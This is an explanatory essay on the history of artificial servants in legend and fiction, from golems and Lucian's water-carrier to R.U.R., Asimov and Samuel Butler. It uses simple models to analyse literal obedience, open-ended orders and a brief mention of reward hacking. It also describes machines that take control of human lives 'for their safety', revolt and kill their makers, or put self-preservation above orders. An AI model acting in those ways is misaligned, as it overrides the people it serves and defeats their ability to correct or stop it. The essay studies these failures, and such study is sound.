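The heroic golem was the last to appear, and in print the golem did housework before it defended anyone. Schäfer tells the Prague legend in the opposite order, with Loew making his golem to defend the Jews and trouble following when the rabbi's wife set it to housework. *Golem Revival*, published by the US National Endowment for the Humanities, says that the golem did only domestic tasks until 1909, when Yudl Rosenberg published a supposed eyewitness account of how it protected Prague's Jews from accusations of ritual murder. Rosenberg had written the account himself. His golem punishes criminals but, as Leiman notes, never kills anyone. In Paul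 Wegener's film of 1920, the golem both defends the Jews and goes on a rampage. Karel Čapek published a play the same year, and later described its robots as golems "made flesh by mass production".

### A stop on the golem's own forehead

Erasing one letter turns Arnold's golem back into clay, however large it is. But the letter is on the golem, so it rises out of reach as the golem grows. Earlier makers didn't have this problem because their methods relied on speech. Zeira stopped Rava's man by speaking to him, and the German pietists recited their letters backwards to unmake a golem.

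A careful maker could still let his golem grow too tall, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a new golem's forehead is 60 cm above the ground and rises by 2 cm a day, and that its maker can reach up to 210 cm. After *t* days the forehead is at 60 + 2*t* cm, so after day 75 he can no longer reach the letter on it. He inspects the golem every 30 days. The forehead is at 120 cm on day 30 and 180 cm on day 60, still 30 cm below the limit of his reach. By his next inspection, on day 90, it is at 240 cm, which is 30 cm too high.

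His measurements are correct, and on day 60 he can stop the golem, but he needs to know whether he will still be able to stop it at the next inspection. In 30 days it will grow 60 cm, so he should erase the letter at any inspection where the forehead is above 210 − 60 = 150 cm. By that rule he would have acted on day 60. If he inspected every week, he could let it reach 196 cm. If it grew 6 cm a day and he still came once a month, the limit would be 30 cm, which is lower than its height when new, so he could not safely keep it at all.

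The rule works only if the maker knows how fast his golem grows and is willing to destroy it while it still seems manageable. He has a reason to wait, because a bigger golem can carry more water. According to Grimm, people routinely erased the letter in time, and the man who died had been careless.

The trick with the boots makes the golem bend down so that Elijah can reach the letter again, but it also brings all that clay over his head. Erasing the letter then removes whatever was holding the clay up. If a clay figure keeps its proportions as it grows, its weight increases with the cube of its height, so a golem that weighs 6 kg at 60 cm will weigh 162 kg at 180 cm and 384 kg at 240 cm. Erasing the letter from a distance, with a wet rag on a long pole, would have been much safer. It would probably also have spared him the scar in Emden's version, where he is hurt because he has to stand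 within the golem's reach to stop it.

Weisel's golem also carries the formula that must be removed to stop it, but Loew can reach it even during the rampage. He forgets to take it out, and once he is reminded, the Sabbath law nearly prevents him from acting. Making the formula easier to reach would not have helped. He needed someone else to check on Friday afternoon that he had removed it.

### The Golem of Rehovot

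In 1965, a year after Norbert Wiener published *God & Golem, Inc.*, Scholem gave the dedication speech for a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. He named the machine after the golem and said that the Golem of Rehovot could "well compete with the Golem of Prague". He explained that the old golem was based on combinations of the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while the new one needed only two signs, 0 and 1. He called this progress and thought the old kabbalists would have been glad of the simplification.

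Gelbin sees Scholem's speech as an attempt to take the golem back from the Christian writers who had made it a sign of Jewish decadence. Fifty years earlier, Scholem had written a poem complaining about the golem in Gustav Meyrink's popular novel. Although his speech referred to the golem of Prague, his comparison of letters with binary digits best fits the golem of the medieval pietists, which came to life through combinations of letters, did no work, and went back into the ground when its makers recited the combinations in reverse.

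## How can a machine do harm by obeying?

Arnold's golem crushed its maker with its weight, and the order he gave it was harmless in itself. In stories of literal obedience, the order causes the harm because the servant carries it out exactly. These stories range from a Greek satire of the second century AD to American science fiction of 1947, and a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

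### The water-carrier

The oldest example is in Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a comic dialogue about educated men who believe absurd stories. One of them, Eucrates, says that in his youth he travelled up the Nile with Pancrates, an Egyptian who had learned magic during twenty-three years underground. Whenever they stopped, Pancrates would dress a broom, a door-bar or a pestle in clothes and say a spell over it. It then walked about like a man, drew water, bought food and cooked. A second spell turned it back into wood.

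Pancrates would not teach anyone these spells, so Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the first, which had only three syllables. The next day, while Pancrates was out, he brought the pestle to life and told it to carry water. When it came back with a full jar, he told it to stop and be a pestle again, but it kept fetching water and pouring it out until the house was full. He cut it in two with an axe, and each half picked up a jar. When Pancrates came home, he turned both halves back into wood and then disappeared.

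Eucrates apparently wanted one jar of water, since he told the pestle to stop as soon as he had it, but he never said how much to carry. In A. M. Harmon's 1921 translation of Lucian, he tells the pestle to carry water. In the Fowlers' 1905 translation, he orders it "to become a water-carrier", which is even less specific because it gives the pestle an occupation rather than a task to finish. Lucian didn't mean the tale as a warning. Eucrates tells it to prove that magic exists, and the sceptical narrator calls it nonsense that will frighten the children.

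Lucian's tale inspired Goethe's 1797 poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), which changes two details. Goethe's apprentice once knew the word that stops the broom but has forgotten it, whereas Eucrates never heard it. The apprentice also tells the broom what the water is for, saying it should flow "zum Zwecke" ("for the purpose") and fill the bath. The broom fills the bath, then every basin, and then the hall and the stairs. A human servant would have understood that he should stop when the bath was full.

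As the water rises, the apprentice calls the broom spiteful and a creature from hell, and thinks he sees something terrible in its face. But the broom is doing exactly what it did when he was pleased with it, and the only change is that the bath is now full.

### Where the order and the wish part

The gap between what these masters ordered and what they wanted has a simple structure. Suppose that a servant is filling a cistern that holds *C* litres, and call the amount it has carried so far *W*. The servant maximises *W*. The master gains from every litre until the cistern is full and loses by every litre after that, so the value of the work to him, *V*, is

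- *V* = *W*, while *W* is no more than *C*;
- *V* = *C* − *b*(*W* − *C*), once *W* is more than *C*.

Here *b* is the damage done by a spilled litre relative to the benefit of a litre in the cistern. Until *W* reaches *C*, the servant and master rank the possible actions the same way, because both prefer more water to less. After that their rankings are reversed, so the servant still ranks fetching another jar highest, while the master ranks it below standing idle.

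If the cistern holds 300 litres, the servant carries 60 litres an hour, and *b* is 1, the cistern is full after 5 hours, when *V* is 300. After 8 hours the servant has carried 480 litres, 180 of them onto the floor, and *V* is down to 120. After 10 hours *V* is 0, and the master is no better off than if he had never given the order. In most houses a litre on the floor does more harm than a litre in the cistern does good, so *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is 5, *V* falls to 0 after 6 hours.

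Nothing in the first 5 hours would warn him. A servant that maximises *W* and a servant that aims at a full cistern behave identically until the water reaches the brim, so a master who tried out his servant for an hour, or for four, could not tell which kind he had. (A related gap in present AI models goes by the name of reward hacking.)

Whether the gap matters depends on how strong the servant is. If the servant brings 60 litres an hour and the household uses 60, the cistern never overflows, and the master may always believe that he gave a good order. If the household uses only 40, the surplus of 20 litres an hour fills an empty cistern in 15 hours. Two such servants would bring 120 litres an hour, which quadruples the surplus to 80 and fills the cistern in 3 hours and 45 minutes. A master who has found a weak servant safe therefore cannot assume that a stronger one with the same order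 will be safe too.

The axe causes this doubling when water is already on the floor. If the apprentice splits the broom after 6 hours in the household that uses no water, where *b* is 1, there are already 60 litres on the floor. The two halves then bring 120 litres an hour, and *V* reaches 0 after 8 hours instead of 10. If he then split both halves, the flow would be 240 litres an hour. This is unstable correction as well as literal obedience, since each blow increases the flow.

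A stopping rule fixes the original fault. If the order is "carry water until the cistern is full, then stop", the servant gains nothing by carrying another jar once it is full, which is also when the master wants no more. But the rule needs a reliable sign that the cistern is full. A cracked cistern might never fill, so a cautious master would add "or until you have carried 300 litres".

### Orders with a definite end

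A stopping rule works on the water-carrier because the harm comes from carrying too much water. In Herman Melville's story *The Bell-Tower* (1855), the machine's task already has a definite end, one stroke on a bell at one o'clock, but that stroke kills the man who arranged it.

Bannadonna, the builder of a great Italian bell-tower, makes a metal figure to strike the hours. Every hour it is meant to come out of a sentry-box, slide along a groove to the bell, hit it and go back. Bannadonna winds the figure so that it will first emerge at one, then goes to the bell to improve the face of Una, one of twelve dancing girls carved round it to represent the hours. He becomes absorbed in the work, with his back to the machine. At one o'clock it slides out to strike Una's hand and hits his head, which is in between.

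Melville offers this only as conjecture. Nobody saw the death, and the two magistrates who found the body sank the figure at sea and never told what they knew. Most of the townspeople suspected the supernatural, and Melville leaves room for it. On an earlier visit the magistrates had thought that the figure shifted under its cloak, and on the way down they heard what sounded like a footstep in the belfry, though Bannadonna assured them that they had left no soul there. In his last paragraph, however, Melville favors the mechanical account, writing that the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord, "but, in obedience, slew him".

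Bannadonna wanted the bell to ring at one, and would certainly have wanted the machine to wait if someone stood in the way. But he built a device that swung its arms at a set place and time. As long as that place was empty, the swing rang the bell. When his head was there, the machine completed its motion and hit him instead of the bell, so it failed even at its intended purpose. According to rumours that Melville reports, the bell-striker was only a first trial, and Bannadonna planned to stock the earth with iron slaves stronger than the lion and more cunning than the ape. They would be called Talus, a name that recalls the bronze guard of Crete.

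The order in W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902) is just as definite. Mr White gets a dried paw from an old soldier. It grants three wishes to each of three men, and although it is a charm rather than a machine, it acts on a spoken order without further guidance. White can't think of anything he lacks, so he follows his son Herbert's suggestion and wishes for two hundred pounds to clear the house, which EBSCO's *The Monkey's Paw by W. W. Jacobs* takes to mean paying off the mortgage. The next day a man from Herbert's firm visits to say that the machinery there has killed Herbert. The firm admits no liability but offers his parents £200.

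White wanted the money in addition to what he already had. He received exactly the sum he named, and only once, so his case is unlike the flood. The fault is that his wish specified only the sum, when £200 can reach a family in many ways that White would have ranked very differently.

Ten days after Herbert's death, White's wife makes him wish their son alive again. Herbert was so badly injured that White had recognised the body only by its clothing. When something knocks at the front door that night, White fears that his son has come back in that condition. He makes his third wish just before his wife gets the door open, and the road outside is empty. Jacobs never shows what was knocking, so White's fear is the only evidence that the second wish went wrong in the same way as the first.

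### An order that is never finished

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), servants far more powerful than the water-carrier follow an equally open-ended order. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a rival shop full of humanoids, small black machines controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

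The humanoids are polite and describe themselves as incapable of crime. They are supposed to obey people as well as guard them, but guarding comes first. By the next day they are serving in the drugstore, unloading trucks and helping the police. When Underhill drives through a stop light, one of them tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings under the Directive, and that humanoids will soon drive every car. Earlier, when he told another that he preferred to run his own business and take care of himself, it replied that this was impossible under the Directive.

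The humanoids eventually forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, they perform brain surgery on people who find this frustrating, who then no longer want to resist and forget that they ever did.

In *With Folded Hands*, Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He explains that a war over one of his earlier discoveries ruined his planet, so he built the humanoids to help humanity and designed them so that no one could exploit them. He and Underhill try to destroy the controlling brain and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back contented, and Underhill ends up sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov's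 essentially benevolent robots.

Sledge presumably wanted people to be safe so that they could get on with their lives, but his machines kept them safe by taking control of those lives. A stopping rule like the water-carrier's would not have prevented this. A servant filling a cistern has no more to do once it is full, but the job of guarding people never ends, because someone who is safe tonight may fall downstairs tomorrow. No level of safety is enough either, because as long as some risk remains, the machines can carry out the order better by removing it.

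Suppose, using made-up figures, that a man's yearly chance of serious injury is 1 in 100 from driving, 1 in 200 from football, 1 in 1,000 from carpentry and 1 in 10,000 from cooking. Forbidding driving and football would remove about 93 per cent of the risk, and many people would think even that excessive. The humanoids would go on to forbid carpentry and then cooking. Early in the story Underhill whistles as he mends a screen door, but the humanoids' order does not include his pleasure, so even the smallest risk outweighs it.

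Sledge could have added a limit. If he had chosen a date, people would have lost all protection on that date, including protection from war. If he had chosen an acceptable level of risk, the machines would still have had to watch everyone forever to keep the risk there, and they could have used any means, including surgery. The rule for the water-carrier works because at some point the master has everything he wanted from it, but Sledge's machines never reach that point.

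### Would more careful masters have been safe?

A sceptic could say these are simply tales of careless masters. Eucrates used magic he had only half learned, Bannadonna stood in front of his own machine, and White ignored a soldier who had thrown the paw on the fire and told him to let it burn. On this view, a sensible person who worded his orders properly would be safe.

The sceptic is mostly right about the water-carriers. "Bring one jar and then stop" would probably have kept Eucrates's house from flooding, though the pestle might have ignored the second half of that order, since it had obeyed a command to carry water but not a command to stop. It would also still have been walking when Pancrates returned. Goethe's apprentice mentioned a full bath in his order, and needed only to tell the broom to stop once the bath was full.

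A better-worded order would not have saved Bannadonna. A human watchman could follow "Strike, unless somebody is in the way", but a clockwork figure that cannot detect a person could not. He needed a catch to hold the figure back until he had left the belfry, or a firm habit of never working in front of it once he had wound it. Either would have been a kind of care, so the sceptic is half right. But Bannadonna was a careful workman. He set the figure to emerge at exactly the right moment, and he oiled its groove so well that it came up behind him without a sound.

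White's position was worse, because the holy man who put the spell on the paw wanted to show that people who interfere with fate do so "to their sorrow". The paw's first owner used his third wish to ask for death. If White had wished for £200 without harm to his family, the spell's purpose would still have required some other sorrow. Careful wording helps much more with an indifferent servant. Suppose that £200 could arrive in 1,000 ways, of which 10 involve a death, and that an indifferent servant picks one at random. The chance of a death is 1 in 100. If White's wording rules out nine of the ten deadly ways, the chance falls to 1 in 991, whereas a hostile servant would always pick the deadly way that remains.

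The monkey's paw therefore does what its maker intended, and White is the person he intended it for. So the story is a weaker example of literal obedience than it first appears, although Norbert Wiener later used it, along with Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", to warn about learning machines.

Sledge is the hardest to call careless. He had seen people misuse one of his inventions, so he made sure that nobody could misuse the next. The same precaution kept him from correcting it when he wanted to.

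Rewording his Directive is also harder than it looks. If Sledge had told the humanoids to keep people happy as well as safe, they could have done it quickly by operating on people's brains, and they already claim to serve human happiness. An order to guard only those who ask for protection would have spared Underhill, but it would also have let a man planning a war refuse protection. An order only to stop people killing one another would have let them cook and do carpentry, but the humanoids would still have had to watch everybody all the time. Sledge wanted people to be both safe and free, and these aims conflict. Better wording could have specified how much of one to give up for the other, but someone would still have had to choose a balance that was right for every planet the humanoids reached.

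Even an indifferent servant with a modest task needs a very complete order. Ordinary requests depend on conditions so obvious that nobody mentions them, such as not flooding the house. Suppose that an order depends on 100 of these, and that a careful master has a 99 per cent chance of thinking of each one, independently of the rest. The chance that he thinks of them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Even if he misses each condition only once in a thousand times, he still leaves something out of about one order in ten. Most omissions will never matter, because the servant will never meet a situation where the missing condition applies, but a servant that works day and night will meet more of these situations.

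People can be less careful with a machine they know how to stop. Pancrates used enchanted brooms and pestles at every halt on his journey, and turned them back into wood when he had finished. In Williamson's story, Underhill's old android starts to clear away a dinner that nobody has eaten. He repeats "Stop, stop!" slowly, in the proper pitch and rhythm, then tells it to set the table, and it shuffles back with the plates. It is as literal as Goethe's broom, but Underhill corrects the mistake in a few seconds. Knowing how to stop the machine would also have saved Eucrates, since a house takes a while to fill with water one jar at a time, but not Bannadonna, who had no warning before his machine struck him.

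## When did artificial servants acquire their own reasons to kill?

Artificial beings with their own reasons for killing became famous in 1818 with the novel *Frankenstein*, though its creature is hardly a servant. Lucian's pestle had flooded a house without any wish to do harm, and the golem of Prague flew into a rage in Weisel's version of 1847, but Weisel gave it no motive. In a later story by Ambrose Bierce, a machine seems to strangle its inventor for beating it at chess. Servants in the ordinary sense acquired their own reasons to kill about a century after *Frankenstein*, in the play *R.U.R.*, whose robots wipe out mankind. *Frankenstein*, Bierce's story and *R.U.R.* differ on where the motive comes from, and so on what the maker should have done.

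### The deserted creature

In Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein, a young man from Geneva, discovers how to give life to dead matter and builds a man. He wants gratitude from it rather than work, and looks forward to a new species that will bless him as its creator. When the creature opens its eyes, its appearance disgusts him and he runs out of the room. It comes to his bed, smiles and tries to speak, and he runs away again. He makes no arrangements for it, and they don't talk until about two years later.

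By then the creature has learned to speak by eavesdropping on a family in a cottage, and has taught itself to read. It has also found Victor's notes on how he made it. When it shows itself to the family, its appearance terrifies them. Later it meets Victor's young brother William and kills him. On hearing the boy's surname, the creature tells him that he belongs to its enemy and will be its first victim. It says it took him by the throat to silence him, but it exults over the body, then plants evidence that leads to an innocent servant's execution. The political theorist Langdon Winner calls William's death unintentional in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), but the novel doesn't support that reading.

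When Victor and the creature meet in the Alps, the creature promises to be docile if Victor does his duty to it. It asks him to make a female companion and promises to live with her far from people. Victor agrees and starts work, but then tears up the half-finished female while the creature watches. It later tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master." This is the exchange of roles that LaGrandeur looked for in much older stories. The creature then kills Victor's closest friend and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride.

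The creature therefore kills for revenge, first for the way Victor and others have treated it and then for a broken promise. Readers disagree about what would have prevented the killings.

### Making or neglecting

Perhaps Victor's mistake was to make a living being at all, and the only safe choice was not to. He says something like this when he offers his ruin as a lesson in how dangerous knowledge can be. Shelley seems to agree in her introduction to the 1831 edition, where she calls any human attempt to imitate the Creator's work supremely frightful.

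Winner blames Victor's neglect. He reads Frankenstein as a novel about things that people create but "not in a context of sufficient care", and he complains that Hollywood has hidden this. In the familiar film version, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake, so a better brain would have prevented the violence. Shelley's creature has no criminal brain and is still benign when Victor deserts it. Winner applies the lesson to technology in general, since people build powerful systems and then stop thinking about them. He says Victor believed first that his invention would be perfect and later that it was a disaster he could do nothing about, and both beliefs excused him from looking after it.

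The order of events supports Winner, because the creature harms nobody until people have deserted it and driven it away. But a loving maker might not have been enough. Winner plays down the creature's appearance and says the horror lies first in Victor's terror at his own success. The family in the cottage knew nothing of that success, and they were terrified too, except for the blind father, who spoke kindly to the creature until the others came in. To be safe, Victor would have had to keep the creature company and also give it either a less frightening face or a home away from people.

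Winner's best evidence is the quotation from Milton's *Paradise Lost* on the title page of *Frankenstein*, in which Adam asks whether he ever requested his maker to make him. The quotation also supports the other side, because Adam is complaining that God created him without asking, and even a maker who took excellent care of him would have done that.

The companion is a harder case for Winner. By then Victor had admitted that he owed the creature something, and he stopped work because he had finally thought about the consequences. The creature had promised to keep away from people, but the female had not, and she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". The pair could also have children who would threaten the human race. About a billion people were alive in 1818. If Victor expected his refusal to lead to four deaths, then by a simple count of deaths he should have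 refused whenever the chance of extinction was above four in a billion. The same rule would forbid almost any invention for which somebody could imagine a terrible outcome, so he also needed some evidence of how likely extinction was. His worry was still reasonable, but once he had made the first creature, breaking his promise was dangerous too, and it led to the deaths of his friend and his bride.

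### The chess-player

In Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, a thump from the workshop interrupts the inventor Moxon as he tells the narrator that machines think about their work. He goes in, and the narrator hears a scuffle. Moxon comes back with four parallel scratches on his cheek and says a machine lost its temper because he had left it running with nothing to act on.

The narrator leaves, then returns uninvited and finds Moxon playing chess by candlelight against a squat figure in a crimson fez. The figure shrugs as if annoyed and bangs on the table. Moxon calls checkmate and quickly steps behind his chair. Wheels whirr inside the figure. It begins to shake, then springs across the table and takes Moxon by the throat. In a flash of light, the narrator sees that its painted face looks calm and thoughtful.

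Moxon built the machine to play chess, and his own theory would explain the murder. He believes that all matter is alive, and that when a man shapes it into a tool, it absorbs some of his intelligence and purpose. The more complex the machine and its work, the more it absorbs. Bierce doesn't say why Moxon wanted a chess-player, but a man who builds one presumably wants it to win, and on this theory the machine would come to want that too. Its maker could then make it less wilful only by making it simpler.

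Bierce also allows more ordinary explanations. The narrator thinks the whirring sounds like a catch slipping off a toothed wheel, so perhaps the machine broke and Moxon was in its way. The shrug and the blow on the table count against this, but the narrator had just spent an evening hearing about thinking machines and may have read intention into what he saw. A man may also have been hiding inside. As background to the story, Library of America (2018) describes the Turk, a famous fake automaton whose cabinet held a full-grown chess master. Magnetic pieces let him follow the game from below, and a linkage made the wooden arm copy his own. Bierce's figure sits on what looks like a box, and nobody sees its legs. The narrator, the only witness to Moxon's death, woke up in hospital three days later, and he ends by saying that he is now less sure of what he saw.

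Moxon could have protected himself without knowing which explanation was true. The machine had already clawed him that evening. He could have let it win, fastened it to its seat, or fitted a switch on his own side of the table.

Samuel Butler began writing about machines taking over in 1863. Library of America's introduction to Bierce's story overlooks him when it calls the story almost certainly the first to raise the possibility that artificial intelligence could become sinister. Bierce's machine is unusual for its petty motive.

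### The robots

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The robots are made of artificial flesh instead of metal. In Selver and Playfair's English version, several people shape them, each with a different aim. Old Rossum, who discovers the living substance, wants to prove that God is unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wants the cheapest possible worker, so he leaves out everything that doesn't help with work, such as enjoying music. Harry Domin, who manages the factory, wants to free everyone from labour and poverty. The factory's robots cost $150 each, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and each replaces two and a half workmen.

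Ten years later the robots revolt and kill everyone but Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about the cause. Dr Gall, the head of research, confesses that he has secretly altered a few hundred robots over the past three years, chiefly in what he calls their "irritability". Domin's wife Helena had asked him to, hoping that robots would not hate people if they were more like them. Busman, the business manager, says this doesn't matter, because only one robot in a million was altered. He blames the number of robots, which he says was set by demand and made it certain that they would some day be stronger than people. Gall also blames the governments of Europe for teaching robots to fight. Alquist thinks it was a crime to make robots at all.

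Busman's figures don't support his conclusion, even if they are right. A few hundred leaders are enough if the other robots obey them. The managers say that ordinary robots have no will of their own, and robot soldiers had already killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. The robots' manifesto is also a set of orders: kill all mankind, spare the factories and then return to work. Most of the robots may therefore have had no motive of their own and simply obeyed new masters. The leaders did need numbers and weapons to win, as Busman says, but the other robots would probably have kept working if no one had led them.

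Radius is the only leader whose thinking Čapek shows. Gall gave him a better brain than other robots, and Helena put him in the library so that he could read everything. He tells her that he wants no master and wants to be master over people. After the massacre he tells Alquist that anyone who wants to be like human beings must slaughter and dominate, and that he should read history. Domin makes a similar point when he tells Helena that "nobody can hate man more than man." She succeeded in making some robots more human, but the result was the opposite of what she wanted.

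People had several chances to prevent the robots' revolt. A strict factory rule required any robot that went berserk to be ground up in the stamping mill. When Radius went berserk, Helena had him spared, although Gall warned her that this was dangerous. Later she stopped the chief engineer from shooting him. Domin planned to replace the universal robots with national ones of different colours and languages, who would hate one another too much to unite, but he hadn't yet begun. The managers could also have bargained with old Rossum's manuscript, because the robots could not reproduce and only the manuscript explained how to make more of them. Helena burned it on the morning of the attack, hoping to close the factory.

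The surest course would have been to end robot production much earlier. Universities were already petitioning to restrict it because women had stopped having children. But the shareholders refused, governments wanted more soldiers, and manufacturers wanted more workers. Gall says people would stone anyone who demanded a complete stop, since having robots do the work is so convenient. Before any robot wanted to rebel, people already depended on robots too much to stop making them.

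A year after their victory, the robots have nine million spindles running day and night and no room left to store what they make. When Alquist asks whom it is for, Radius answers that they had thought it was for future generations. Although the robots now have goals of their own, they are still doing the job that young Rossum designed them for.

### Asimov's reply

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their creators. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he pointed out that people put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, and argued that engineers would make robots, like other manufactured articles, as safe as they could. In his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a character uses the name "Frankenstein complex" for the fear Asimov objected to, and concedes that the fear has some justification.

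Asimov's own robots obey three laws, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's laws would have changed all three earlier plots. Victor's creature could not have hurt William, even after Victor deserted it on its first night, and Moxon could have safely beaten his machine at chess. But Asimov assumes that a maker can decide what a machine cares about and that nobody will change it afterwards. Shelley's story depends on a maker who cannot control what his creature cares about, and in Čapek's, someone changes the robots later.

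"Runaround" shows that the laws can cause trouble even when everybody respects them. Two men on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, but later find him circling it and talking nonsense. Powell works out that Donovan gave the order casually, without saying that their lives depended on it, so the Second Law is driving Speedy forward only weakly. Speedy is also an expensive model, so his makers strengthened his Third Law, and something near the pool is dangerous to him.

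A simple model shows why he gets stuck. Suppose that the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *a*. The danger pushes him back with a strength of *p* at the edge of the pool, which falls steadily to nothing at a distance *L*. At a distance *d* the push is *p*(1 − *d*/*L*), and it equals the pull when

*d* = *L*(1 − *a*/*p*).

Suppose *L* is 3 km, *a* is 2 and *p* is 3. The order and the push away from the pool then balance 1 km from it. At half a kilometre the push is 2.5, so Speedy retreats, and at 2 km it is only 1, so he advances again. The balance fixes his distance from the pool but not his direction, so he can circle it. An ordinary robot with a *p* of 1.5 would have walked straight to the pool, because the push would never have reached 2. Speedy would have done the same if Donovan had given an urgent order with an *a* of 4.

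The men first try to drive Speedy back to them by adding to the danger, throwing acid that gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. He retreats some distance and stops. In the model, doubling *p* to 6 moves the balance point from 1 km to 2 km, so he would only circle farther out. Finally Powell walks into the sunlight, where he would soon die without help. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy runs to save him.

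As Asimov words the laws, the Second always outranks the Third, so this standoff should never happen. In the story, however, the laws behave like forces, and a strong need for self-preservation under the Third Law can cancel a weak order under the Second. Speedy has only the aims his makers and operators gave him, and he still nearly kills two people. In "With Folded Hands", published five years later, even an overriding duty to protect people is dangerous.

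### Are these stories about machines?

*R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein* can easily be read as stories about people rather than machines. Čapek named his robots after forced labour, and Domin dreams of an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves". Helena first comes to the factory to liberate the robots, and their manifesto addresses robots throughout the world much as Marx and Engels addressed the workers. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton publicly discussed the play in London, Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to the web guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Shelley's creature resembles an abandoned child, or a foreigner whom everyone fears on sight, and Winner mentions that many critics connect the book with Shelley's own family.

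The artificial servants' motives are also human. Slaves had reasons to resent their masters, as Aristotle recognised in the case of war captives. An author can write about a slave revolt and give the slaves artificial bodies, but readers then learn about slavery rather than about what a machine would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, makes the more general objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the real world from things somebody invented for a story. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces it to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He says that people who hear about advanced AI often bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They reason as if the events had happened on some other planet and might happen again here, even though they don't believe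 the films are prophecies. He once caught himself doing this when someone used a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that there was no such person.

Stories mislead partly because authors have to keep readers interested. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humankind goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. An author also has to choose one course of events and cannot write "I don't know". The revolt in *R.U.R.* needs Gall to alter some robots, governments to arm them, Helena to save Radius, and the ordinary robots to follow him. The audience sees all four happen, but if each had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole plot would have a chance of 1 in 16.

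His most technical point is about how much evidence a scenario needs before it deserves serious attention. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A scenario as detailed as a film might start with odds of 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, and seven more bits would make them 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and people who start from a film skip the work of gathering it.

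None of this shows that machines are safe. Yudkowsky complains that films make people picture robot armies that win or lose after a long struggle, when a much more intelligent machine might not need a long struggle to win. By his argument, reassuring stories aren't evidence either. Asimov's robots are as imaginary as Čapek's, so the Three Laws don't show that engineers could build a safe robot. The figure of 1 in 16 applies only to Čapek's plot, and the chance of a revolt happening in some other way could be higher.

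A story can also show that something is possible, though not that it is likely, if its important steps could happen in reality. *Moxon's Master* fails this test because Moxon's theory requires matter to absorb the purposes of anyone who works on it, and there is no good reason to believe that it does. Victor's worry about the companion passes, since no promise can bind someone who does not yet exist. *R.U.R.* passes in part, because workers who follow any order in the right form will follow a usurper's orders, whether they are robots or human soldiers.

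Čapek was probably writing about workers, but he also gave Gall an engineering reason for one of his changes. Early in the play, Gall is making nerves for pain because robots who feel none put their hands into machinery and break their fingers. Ten years later, Radius flinches at a needle and trembles when Gall describes the stamping mill to him. In Asimov's story, Speedy's makers strengthened his Third Law for a similar reason, to protect an expensive machine. In both cases, a manufacturer that wants to save money gives its product a reason to protect itself, which can then conflict with its orders. This can happen even if the machine is not a slave and has no grievance, and anyone can check the reasoning without believing in robots. But Asimov also needed something to go wrong for his story, so Speedy's circling doesn't show how often a real machine would get stuck.

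## Who first argued that machines might come to rule people?

As far as anyone has found, it was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it appeared, and in June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler gave general reasons to expect machines to end up ruling people, whereas in stories such as *Frankenstein* an artificial being turns on people because of what happens in the plot. He developed his argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. The novel presents the argument as "The Book of the Machines", written by a local professor.

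### Butler's argument

Put together from both versions, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines improve much faster than animals and plants.
2. People keep and copy the machines that serve them best, so machines evolve much as livestock do under a breeder.
3. Machines increasingly regulate themselves.
4. People come to depend on machines.
5. So people will end up serving machines.

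To support the first premise, Butler compares the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship of his day. To support the second, he says that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for living things. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and, he says, may one day drive clocks to extinction.

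The third premise matters most to Butler, because he expects self-regulation to do for machines what intellect has done for people. The professor in *Erewhon* describes one train whistling to another, which then gets out of the way. The second train still needs its driver's ears, but a later one might hear for itself. To show how much people depend on machines, the professor claims that if they lost every machine, including knives and clothes, they would die out within six weeks. In the letter, Butler says that more men every day are "bound down as slaves" to tend machines.

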